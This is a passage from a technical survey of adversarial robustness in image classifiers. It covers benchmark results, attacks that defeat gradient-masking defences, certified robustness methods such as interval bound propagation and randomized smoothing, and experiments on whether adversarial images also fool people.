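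The second loss deals with a specific form of gradient masking. A network turns a score for each label into a probability. Suppose the scores are 10 for the correct label, 7 for the runner-up and 4 for the third. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 wouldn't change any answer, but the probability of the correct label would be so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1. The usual loss then has a gradient of zero. In its simplest form, the difference of logits ratio is

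−(score of the correct label − best other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

which gives −(10 − 7) / (10 − 4) = −0.5 before the multiplication and −0.5 after it. An attacker can therefore still see which way to go.

Talluri reports that when Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defences with AutoAttack, they found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. But AutoAttack doesn't change, so later defences can do well against it without being robust. Talluri cites a newer attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. The recommended practice is to add an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence. RobustBench therefore invites adaptive attacks from outside researchers and lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has measured for each defence next to the AutoAttack result.

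### MeanSparse under a stronger attack

The difference between these two figures decides which network tops the list. MeanSparse is an operation that researchers add to a network after adversarial training. It replaces any internal value close to its average with that average, which removes small changes caused by an attack. Adding it to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues seemed to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%.

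However, an operation that returns the same output for a range of inputs has zero gradient across that range. An attacker can get around this with a technique called BPDA, which runs the real operation to compute the network's answer but uses a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. With BPDA, Auto-PGD reduced the figure to 73.10%. The table's other two rows show the same operation on a different CIFAR-10 network and on CIFAR-100, RobustBench's list for a similar collection with 100 classes.

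| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In each case the stronger attack removes the whole gain and leaves the network slightly worse than before. Similarly, a 2021 defence added a block designed to absorb small disturbances to a network with a robust accuracy of 66.56%. The defended network scored 71.28% at first, but this fell to 64.20% when attackers computed their changes on the original network and transferred them.

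Corrections of this kind spread slowly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 comparison of 186 robust networks, still lists the MeanSparse version as the most robust on CIFAR-10 because it uses the AutoAttack figures.

### The record since 2018

The table shows the main advances in RobustBench's April 2026 list for CIFAR-10, with the best known robust accuracy for each. The perturbation budget is 8/255, except for TRADES, which used a slightly smaller 0.031.

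| Year | What was new | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training, for comparison | 94.78% | 0% |
| 2018 | Madry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra images and a larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
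| 2024 | 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Better training methods account for a good part of the gain. Madry and colleagues used a network design called WideResNet-34-10, and the best result on the list for that design without extra or generated images is 58.04%, 14 points above their result. Extra images matter about as much as any other single change. The 2020 network in the table reaches only 57.14% without them. Extra images also help small networks such as PreActResNet-18. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports scores of about 50% for two established methods on that design, and RobustBench lists it at 58.50% with 100 million generated images.

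The network of Bartoldson and colleagues led in 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. Its clean accuracy is only about a point below that of the ordinary network in the table, but that ordinary network isn't strong by current standards. Bunzel puts the best ordinary result on CIFAR-10 at 99.50%. When Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a closely related design, the robust ones' clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points lower on CIFAR-100. The gap might have been wider if the ordinary networks had also trained on millions of generated images.

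Wu and colleagues report a better result than the leader's, with 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. They used a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how the patches relate to each other. Earlier transformers had done worse than WideResNets on small datasets such as CIFAR-10, which Wu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They used 50 million generated images and trained for 10,000 epochs of 50,000 images each, a total of 500 million images including repeats. At their reported speed, this takes about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

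The April 2026 leaderboard doesn't include this network, so the figure comes only from the researchers' own tests. They also used accuracy on the test images to compare some of their settings, which may have raised the result slightly. But the transformer has no operation like MeanSparse that would hide its gradients, so there is no particular reason to expect a large drop under a stronger attack.

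On ImageNet, which has larger images and 1,000 classes, researchers usually halve the budget to 4/255. In Bunzel's comparison, a transformer called Swin-L with MeanSparse added has the highest robust accuracy, 62.12%, with 78.80% clean accuracy. The robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack, so it may be too high for the same reason as the CIFAR-10 figure. RobustBench only covers networks that researchers have submitted, so higher published results may exist.

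### How much more computing power would help

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger networks and more images would eventually solve the problem. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images, and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants (this β is unrelated to the one in TRADES). As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E. Unlike in similar formulas for language models, B and E depend on the quality of the generated images. The researchers estimated the constants from four sets of images, and the formula then predicted the results on two other sets well.

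The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and number of images. If the generated images are perfect, 100 times more computation is best used on a network about 9 times larger and about 11 times as many images. Earlier researchers had used too large a network and too few images. With the same amount of computation as the 2023 record holder, a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million reached 71.59%, about a percentage point higher. The network that reached 73.71% used more computation, over 10²¹ operations.

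Even with much more computation, robust accuracy is forecast to level off near 90%, which is roughly what people achieve on these attacked images (a later section describes the test). Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. This is about a billion times the computation used for their best network, for a gain of some 16 points, or less than two points for each tenfold increase.

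The estimate extends the fitted curve by a factor of about four billion, since the most demanding run used to fit the formula took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations. It assumes that generated images are unlimited in supply and statistically indistinguishable from real ones, that nobody changes the network design or the training method, and that the conversion from loss to accuracy holds far outside the measured range. A second formula gave similar results, but it uses the same kind of curve, so both would be wrong if the curve eventually bends.

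The 10³⁰ figure is therefore best read as an estimate of the compute needed to scale up the 2024 recipe. It is a good reason not to rely on scaling alone, and it doesn't rule out a method that needs less compute. So far, though, changing the design has not helped much. Wu and colleagues' transformer saw as many training images as the leading WideResNet and scored only 1.3 points higher.

### Attacks that training left out

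All the results so far use the kind of attack that the networks were trained against, in which no pixel value changes by more than a set amount. A real attacker could change a few pixels a lot, rotate the image, or shift its colours. Training at 8/255 doesn't directly prepare a network for any of these changes. RobustBench has a separate list for changes measured by Euclidean length, and Wu and colleagues trained separate networks for it.

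A network's average accuracy over several types of attack can be misleading. Suppose it resists three types on 70%, 60% and 50% of images. The average is 60%, but an attacker who can choose the type for each image needs only one to succeed. If the failures are independent, the network resists all three on 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 21% of images.

Talluri describes the largest comparison of this kind, MultiRobustBench (2023), which tested 16 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Under the most damaging attack, the networks did worse than random guessing, even those whose average results had improved. The worst-case result depends on how strong the strongest attacks are, and some large changes to a picture might alter what a person sees in it. In Talluri's own tests on leading networks, worst-case robustness was 23.5 points below the average.

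Training on every type of attack at once takes a lot of computation, and an attacker may still find a new type. In 2025, Dai and colleagues, who built MultiRobustBench, proposed continuing to train a network as new attacks appear while preserving its resistance to earlier ones. They tested this on more than 100 combinations of attacks, but Talluri notes that the method offers no guarantee against types the training has not covered.

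### Defences without adversarial training

Some researchers try to avoid adversarial training by cleaning the image before classifying it. Diffusion purification adds random noise to the input and then removes it with an image generator, hoping to remove the attacker's changes too. DiffPure, a 2022 version, scored 71.29% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. But computing gradients through the many cleaning steps is difficult, and the noise makes the classifier's answer vary from run to run. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that earlier tests had computed the gradients incorrectly and tried too few random draws. With both problems corrected, the protection collapsed, even when the defence took a majority vote over several cleaned copies.

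*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) changes the network itself, using units that behave like coupled oscillators. Each unit has a direction on a circle, and over several steps its neighbours pull that direction towards their own. If an attack disturbs only some units, the others may pull them back. The researchers trained the network first to predict one altered view of an image from another and then to classify images, without using adversarial examples in either stage.

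Because the oscillators start in random directions, the researchers used a version of AutoAttack that averages the gradient over 20 random starts. The network's accuracy was 86.81% on clean images and 76.63% under attack. The second figure is higher than that of any network on RobustBench, but the researchers caution that the leaderboard uses different tests, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

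Another of their tests suggests that the 76.63% is too high. When they tested their network on images made to fool an ordinary ResNet-50, its accuracy fell to 70.59%. An attack designed for a different network should normally do less damage than one designed for the target. Here it did more, so AutoAttack must have missed successful changes within the budget, and the true robust accuracy can't be above 70.59%. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might reduce it further.

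In the same test, the oscillator network without the prediction training scores 64.98% under AutoAttack and 67.05% under the transferred attack, which is the expected order. So the prediction training may have made the gradients less useful to an attacker as well as making the network more robust. It added 11.7 points under AutoAttack alone, but the gain is at most 5.6 points when comparing each network's lower score.

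The design's robustness also depends on the number of dimensions in each oscillator. When the researchers used four instead of two, clean accuracy rose to 92.06% but robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. They suspect that the extra dimensions let an attack change the network's internal values without disturbing the agreement between oscillators, but they have no theory that predicts which settings will be robust.

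## Handwritten digits, guarantees, and small changes that matter

The oscillator network's robust accuracy fell by six points when its designers tried a different attack, and another attack might lower it again. A certificate removes this doubt for a given input by proving that no change up to a stated size can alter the classifier's answer.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show why a failed attack proves little about a network's robustness. They attacked a small network for handwritten digits by changing each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack ran for 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, and the network still labelled an image of an 8 correctly. An exhaustive search then found an altered version within the same limit that the network labelled as a 2.

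Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which a program can produce a certificate. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while accuracy under an attack is an upper bound.

### Bounding a network's outputs layer by layer

To certify an image, a program called a verifier must show that the correct label's score stays above every other score for all changes within the budget. Finding the exact minimum gap between the correct label's score and the next highest can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, therefore distinguish exact methods from conservative ones. A conservative method computes a value that is never larger than the true minimum gap. It certifies the image if this value is positive and otherwise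 declines, even though there may be no damaging change.

The cheapest conservative method is interval bound propagation, which Gowal and colleagues used. It replaces each pixel value with the interval of values an attacker could give it and calculates the resulting interval at every layer. For a layer that computes weighted sums, the rule is

new centre = W × old centre + b

new radius = |W| × old radius

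where W stands for the weights, b for the constants and |W| for the weights without their minus signs. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which turns negative values into 0. The method simply applies it to both ends of the interval.

Suppose an image has two pixel values, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, and each can change by up to 0.1. The first layer computes a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂. The interval for a has centre 0.9 and radius 0.2, so it runs from 0.7 to 1.1, and the interval for b runs from 0.1 to 0.5. Both intervals are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. If the correct label leads by a − b − 0.1, its lead is at least 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.1. This is above zero, so the image gets a certificate.

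If the lead is a − b − 0.3 instead, the lower bound is −0.1 and the method cannot certify the prediction. But a − b always equals 2x₂, which is at least 0.4, so the lead is actually never below 0.1. The computed bound is too low because the method treats a and b as if they varied independently. In a deep network, this looseness builds up from layer to layer, and the final intervals are often too wide to certify anything.

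Gowal and colleagues solved the problem by training the network to suit the method. At each step they took the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible scores for the others, and adjusted the weights to reduce the loss on this worst case. They started with a perturbation budget of zero and raised it slowly. Computing the bounds took only about as much computation as running the network twice. The trained networks had much tighter intervals.

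More precise bounds turned out to train worse networks. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the loosest bounds changing more smoothly as the weights change, which makes training easier. Training only on worst-case intervals still costs a lot of clean accuracy, so recent methods combine it with adversarial training. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use the loss

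(1 − α) × disagreement with a teacher + α × worst-case loss from the intervals

The teacher is a network that has already been adversarially trained. The first term compares the teacher's probabilities for the original image with the new network's probabilities for an attacked copy. In a test on small photographs, lowering α at first raised both certified and clean accuracy, but below a certain value the certificates quickly disappeared.

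After training, researchers use a slower, more precise verifier. It splits the problem into cases, according to whether a ReLU's input is positive or negative, and bounds each case separately. De Palma allowed the verifier up to ten minutes per image.

### What researchers can certify and what they can only test

The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
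|---|---|---|---|
| Melis and colleagues' network | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Its adversarially trained teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | not given | 40.39% |
| First on RobustBench | 93.68% | 73.71% | none |

The true robust accuracy of Melis and colleagues' network lies between 35.84% and 36.69%, a range of less than one percentage point. The teacher's lies between about 0% and 41.99%. The verifier could not certify the teacher on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, but this doesn't show that the teacher is fragile.

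The leading network on RobustBench is far larger and was trained on 300 million generated images, so certifiability alone doesn't explain the gap between 73.71% and 35.84%. The teacher is a fairer comparison because it has the same design as the certifiable network. The certifiable network's accuracy is about 20 points lower than the teacher's on clean images and 5 points lower under attack.

Progress at this budget has been slow. Gowal and colleagues reached 32.04% certified accuracy in 2018, and later researchers reached 35.28% with the same basic method and better settings. Newer methods have mainly raised clean accuracy, from 48.51% to 53.69%. De Palma trained one method six times and reports a half-point margin of error for its average certified accuracy, so differences of a few tenths between methods mean little. SortNet does better with an unusual design that limits how fast its outputs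 can change as the input changes.

Smaller budgets are much easier to certify. At 2/255, Melis and colleagues certify 65.08% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 55.99% for training on intervals alone. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, they certify 93.98% at a budget of 0.3.

### Smoothing a classifier with random noise

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers. It builds a new classifier from an ordinary one by adding random noise to many copies of the image, classifying each copy and returning the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ for every pixel value. Earlier researchers had already proved guarantees for this procedure, but Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that the vote shares alone can justify:

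R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the probability of the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every change to the input with Euclidean length below R.

With only two labels, A and B, the argument runs as follows:

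1. Changing the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ.
2. The proof assumes nothing about the original classifier except that it answers A on a share p_A of the unshifted cloud. It therefore has to cover the classifier that would lose A's share fastest as the cloud moves.
3. That worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with A on one side and B on the other. Its boundary is a distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A) from the original image.
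4. As the cloud moves towards the boundary, A's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − length of δ / σ). It stays above one half until the length of δ reaches σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A), which equals R when there are two labels.

Suppose σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1. The two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. In the worst case, a change of length 0.3 lowers A's share from 90% to 75%, one of length 0.6 lowers it to 53%, and one of length 0.7 lowers it to 45%, where the answer could change.

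A change of 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, so this certificate doesn't cover it. If every value changes by the same amount, a length of 0.64 corresponds to just under 3/255 per value. But the certificate does cover a change of 0.63 in a single value, which exceeds the usual budget. For the certificate to reach 1.74 with the same noise, the classifier would have to give the same answer on at least 99.97% of the noisy copies. More noise would lower that requirement but hide more of the picture.

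Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to choose the answer and another 100,000 to find a value that p_A almost certainly exceeds. If that value isn't above one half, the program abstains. The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate for an image. Certifying an image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the procedure can only certify a radius of about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in the example.

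An attacker can make the program abstain with a change slightly shorter than R. Such a change can bring the vote close to a tie without changing the smoothed classifier's true answer.

The method works with networks of any size that can classify noisy images, so researchers train the networks on such images. In 2019 it was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of the images against changes of length up to 0.5, with 67% accuracy on unaltered images. For changes of length up to 3, they certified only 12%, with 44% accuracy on unaltered images. Changing every value in such a photograph by 4/255, the usual limit for ImageNet, gives a change of length about 6.1.

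More recent results are higher but harder to compare. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a length of 0.75 and 12.5% at 2.0. It also reports 8.52% at 2.0 with σ = 0.25, but Cohen and colleagues' procedure could certify a length of at most 0.95 with that much noise and 100,000 copies. The 8.52% must therefore come from a different calculation and needs an independent check. According to *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), only methods that use diffusion models certify more ImageNet images than the paper's method, and they take 9 to 12 times as long.

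### Small changes that turn one digit into another

A certificate guarantees that small changes to an input won't change a network's answer, even if they change the correct answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) give a simple example in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. A program turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white before a network reads the digit. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.4 rarely moves one across the threshold, and the network's answers are very stable. But a grey stroke of brightness 0.4 can make a 1 look like a 4 to a person. The program erases the stroke, so the network still answers "1".

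Jacobsen and colleagues, and later Tramèr and colleagues, looked for such changes to real test digits. Their automated method worked as follows:

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and collect training images of other digits.
2. Rotate these images by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 of the 28 pixels, slant them and resize them, and keep the version closest to the 8.
3. Move the pixels of the 8 towards that version, by at most 0.3 or 0.4 each.

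In a second version, the method could change any pixel completely but was designed to change as few as possible. It grouped the differing pixels into clusters and used an image generator to select the clusters needed to produce the new digit. Turning an 8 into a 3, for example, mainly requires removing part of the left side. Successful images had an average of about 26 changed pixels out of 784. For comparison, one of the researchers altered 50 test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

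Forty people then each labelled 100 images, half of them unaltered. The people agreed unanimously on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people gave the image the same new label.

| Alteration | Images that people gave a new label |
|---|---|
| Few pixels, automated | 55% |
| At most 0.3 per pixel, automated | 21% |
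| At most 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
| At most 0.4 per pixel, automated | 37% |
| At most 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

The first two figures may be slightly too high. The 2019 paper's table gives 55% and 21%, but its text reports 48 and 14 successes out of 100. For the few-pixel method, the text also reports 34 images that kept their old label and 18 without a clear majority, which add up to 100 only with the 48 successes. The higher figures may include images whose most common label changed without reaching 70%.

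### How often the networks kept the old label

The researchers ran several networks on the successful images and measured how often each network's label matched the new label people gave. Binary-ABS, a defence that first reduces images to black and white, had reached 60% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4. On the successful images with that budget, its labels matched people's only 8% of the time, compared with 51% for an ordinary network. On the images with few changed pixels, the match rate was 47% for Binary-ABS and 80% for the ordinary network.

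The comparison depends partly on which ordinary network serves as the baseline. Jacobsen and colleagues' baseline scored 0% on the images altered by at most 0.3 per pixel, as did most of the robust networks, while the 2020 paper's baseline scored 33%. With only about 21 such images, a few answers can change a network's score substantially.

The clearest result comes from a certified network that Tramèr and colleagues took from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), which combines interval bounds with tighter ones. It has a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST at a budget of 0.4. The network gave the original test label for 96% of the 100 automatically altered images, whether or not the alteration succeeded, but agreed with people on only 63% of them. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

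The proof behind the certificates is correct. It guarantees that the network won't change its answer, and the network hardly ever did. The 87% is misleading only as a measure of accuracy, because it counts the original label as correct for every altered image.

### Why training doesn't penalise too much stability

These networks ignore meaningful changes without doing badly on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a constructed example. The true label is the sign of a feature x₁, which is always +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature x₂, always +1 or −1, is almost unrelated to the label in general. In a tidied dataset, however, x₂ nearly always has the same sign as x₁.

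An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.99 can reverse the sign of x₁ but not of x₂, so a network that has to resist the attacker does best by using x₂ alone. Its robust accuracy on the tidied data is almost perfect. However, changing x₁ from 0.5 to −0.4 changes the true label but not the network's answer. The non-robust features in the section on pixel attacks are useful but too easy to change, whereas x₂ is too hard to change and doesn't determine the true label.

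The digits in MNIST are centred and straightened, which lets classifiers rely on shortcuts that don't help much with handwriting in general. For instance, the number of bright pixels helps to predict an 8 in MNIST, even after changes of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tried to make such shortcuts less useful by rotating and shifting the digits during training. The networks then agreed with people more often on the altered images, but those trained to resist large changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

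Testing for only one kind of error can miss the other completely. Jacobsen and colleagues built a task in which a classifier has to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. Their classifier ignores ten of those dimensions when it measures a point's distance from the centre. An attacker who starts from the inner sphere can cause only invariance errors, by moving a point to the outer sphere along the ignored dimensions, so that the classifier still answers "inner". An attacker who starts from the outer sphere can cause only sensitivity errors, by keeping a point on that sphere but shifting some of its length into the ignored dimensions, so that the classifier changes its answer to "inner".

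### One budget for every image

The smallest change that gives an image a different true label varies from image to image. Suppose it is 0.25 per pixel for one digit and 0.6 for another. A network with a budget of 0.6 must give the same answer for every change up to that size, even one that turns the first digit into something else. With a budget below 0.25, it may still change its answer on the second digit after a change of 0.4 that leaves the digit's true label the same. A budget between 0.25 and 0.6 has both problems, so no single budget suits both digits.

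Jacobsen and colleagues edited images of digits by hand. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, they could change what people saw in about a quarter of the images, and when the limit was 0.4, in most of them. They also found some pairs of digits easier to turn into each other than others, and concluded that a consistent limit for a whole dataset may be hard to set.

A separate budget for each image would fix this problem, but not the one in the goldfinch example from the first section, where a meaningful change and an imperceptible one have the same length.

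### Smaller, individual and differently shaped budgets

The simplest reply is to use a smaller budget. If no change within the budget alters how anyone reads an image, a certificate can't force an invariance error. But the guarantee then doesn't cover larger meaningless changes.

Adversarial training can have side effects on changes larger than its budget. Tramèr and colleagues object that even training against budgets below 0.1 made networks worse than an ordinary one on their altered digits, which had changes of 0.3 or 0.4. Because those changes are far outside such a budget, the result doesn't show that the guarantee within a small budget is misleading. The benefits of training extend less far beyond the budget than these side effects do. A network trained at 0.3 had 92% robust accuracy at that budget but only 7% at 0.4.

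Another reply is to adapt the budget to the image. Two methods on RobustBench are steps towards this. MMA training (2020) is designed to maximise each image's distance from the boundary, and helper-based adversarial training (2021) is designed to avoid distances that are larger than necessary. Their robust accuracies are 41.44% and up to 62.83%, but the leaderboard uses 8/255 for every image, so these results don't show whether the methods choose better budgets. Randomized smoothing also gives each image its own radius, but the radius depends on how consistently the network classifies noisy copies, not on how far the image is from one that people would label differently. Finding that distance requires human judgement or a classifier that already solves the task.

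Changing the distance measure would address the goldfinch problem. Smoothing with equal noise in every direction can certify only a round region. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes newer versions with unequal noise, which certify stretched regions that allow larger changes in some directions than in others, but someone still has to decide which directions are harmless. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance that follows meaning perfectly would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. However, a certificate could be useful with an imperfect distance that improves on the present ones.

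### The budget as a minimum test

Researchers can also keep using a fixed limit on the size of changes without claiming that it defines similarity. On this view, a network that changes its answer after an imperceptible change is clearly defective, but one that passes the test may still have other faults. Jacobsen and colleagues themselves call robustness to such changes "a useful benchmark task".

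This defence works only if a perfect classifier would pass the test, and on MNIST it would not at the larger budgets. If the digits edited by hand are typical, a classifier that always agreed with people would have to change its answer on 26% of images at a budget of 0.3 and on 88% at 0.4, so its robust accuracy could be at most 74% and 12%. The certified accuracies of 93.98% and 87% are well above these limits, so part of each score comes from networks ignoring changes that people notice. The limits are rough because only 50 digits were edited, but a more skilful editor could only lower them.

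The defence is more convincing for photographs, where the usual budgets are much smaller. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, and other work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images. Those changes are two to three times the usual 8/255 and at least eight times the 2/255 at which Melis and colleagues certify most CIFAR-10 images.

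## What people see in images made to fool classifiers

Measuring robust accuracy means assuming that people would still give an altered image its original label, but they often wouldn't for the digits edited by hand. The usual changes to photographs are smaller, and the common view was that they don't affect people at all.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether images made to fool classifiers also fool people by showing them altered photographs for a fraction of a second. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, made smaller changes and set no time limit. They asked people questions such as which of two altered copies looked more like a cat. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes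 Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks to compute their changes. Bartoldson and colleagues studied the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their record-setting network.

| Experiment | Images and size of change | Viewing time | Task | People | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | ImageNet photographs, up to 32/255 per value | 63 to 71 milliseconds | Choose between two classes | 38 | 4 to 9 points more errors than with a control pattern |
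| Veerabadran and colleagues | 256 × 256 photographs, 2/255 to 16/255 per value | Unlimited | Choose between two altered copies | 389 to 396 per experiment | 52% chose as predicted at 2/255 (chance: 50%) |
| Gaziv and colleagues | 224 × 224 photographs, Euclidean length up to 30 | 200 milliseconds | Choose among nine classes | 119 | About 90% of answers differed from the original class at length 30 |
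| Bartoldson and colleagues | 32 × 32 photographs, up to 8/255 per value | Unlimited | Choose among ten classes | 3 | An estimated 90% of answers matched the original label |

### Brief glimpses and forced choices

Elsayed and colleagues computed each change to a photograph using ten ordinary networks at once. Participants saw each picture briefly, followed by a series of black-and-white patterns that cut short the brain's processing of it, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Any change might make a picture harder to recognise, so the researchers also tested each change flipped upside down before it was added to the photograph. The flipped change is just as strong but no longer lines up with the photograph, and it altered fewer than 1.5% of the answers of two other networks.

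People made more mistakes with the upright pattern. The effect size in the table comes from Veerabadran and colleagues, who describe what appears to be the same experiment, with the same number of participants for each pair of classes. They also asked 50 people to tell cats from dogs without a time limit, and the error rate was 13.5% with the upright pattern and 8.9% with the flipped one. They concede that the upright pattern may work partly by hiding important details.

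Elsayed and colleagues also altered pictures that showed neither a dog nor a cat, such as one of an airplane, towards "dog" or "cat". They then asked people which of the two each picture showed. People chose the class that the attack aimed for more than half the time. Hidden details can't explain this result, because neither answer was right.

The later experiments used a similar idea but let people look for as long as they liked. In one, Veerabadran and colleagues altered one copy of a photograph towards "cat" and another towards "truck", then sometimes asked which looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. People's choices depended on the question, so they weren't just picking the sharper copy. On average across all sizes of change, people chose the predicted copy 55% to 57% of the time. At 2/255, they chose it 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A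 neural network that the researchers had not used to compute the changes chose the predicted copy 85.3% of the time.

Despite this shift in preference, people made few errors when they had to classify a single altered image, even at 16/255. The original label therefore still fits nearly all of these pictures, and a network that changes its answer makes a sensitivity error.

Forced-choice tests can also exaggerate how much people and networks have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often predict which label a network will give to a strange image. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features, such as colour, and on the few answers available. When the researchers controlled for such factors, agreement fell to near chance.

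### Why attacks on robust networks change what people see

Gaziv and colleagues used four versions of one network design. One had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training with budgets of 1, 3 and 10 in Euclidean length. The researchers altered photographs by up to 30, a range in which random noise doesn't stop people from recognising the object. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a photograph, a length of 30 is about 20/255 per value. Two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart.

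Changes computed on the ordinary network had hardly any effect on people. Changes computed on the network trained at a budget of 3 led people to give answers that didn't match the original class about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed for a particular class, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a real photograph of that class, within the same limit, had no such effect. The results were much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing doesn't explain them.

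The feature account from the section on pixel attacks suggests why adversarial training affects what people see in these images. An attack on an ordinary network can use non-robust features, which people can't see. A network made robust by adversarial training relies little on those features, so the attack has to alter ones that are harder to change, such as outlines and markings. People use many of the same features to recognize objects. To get a robust network to classify an image as a bird, the attack may have to add something that looks like part of a bird.

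The comparison between the four versions supports this explanation, because they differed only in their training. Images made with the network trained at a budget of 1 affected people less than those made with the network trained at 3. But more robustness didn't always help, because images made with the network trained at 10 needed larger changes to have the same effect. People were still harder to fool than the networks, and it took about twice as large a change to disrupt them at the same rate.

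Elsayed and colleagues influenced people's judgments without using robust networks, but they made two other adjustments. They designed each pattern to fool ten networks, which made it less likely to exploit a flaw in only one of them. They also added a layer to the networks that blurs an image roughly as the eye does, so the attack couldn't rely on details that people can't see.

The changes in the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues are large by the standards of ImageNet benchmarks, where the usual limit of 4/255 per value allows a length of at most about 6.1. Even with the most effective network, people chose the intended class more than 10% of the time only once the change reached a length of about 9. People would therefore probably see a different class in few of the benchmark images, although this would need testing to confirm.

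### Invalid images on CIFAR-10

An invalid adversarial image stays within the perturbation budget but no longer shows its labelled class. Bartoldson and colleagues call such an image deceptive if it shows a different class and ambiguous if it shows nothing clear. For example, an altered picture labelled "horse" might look like a dog, or like no particular animal.

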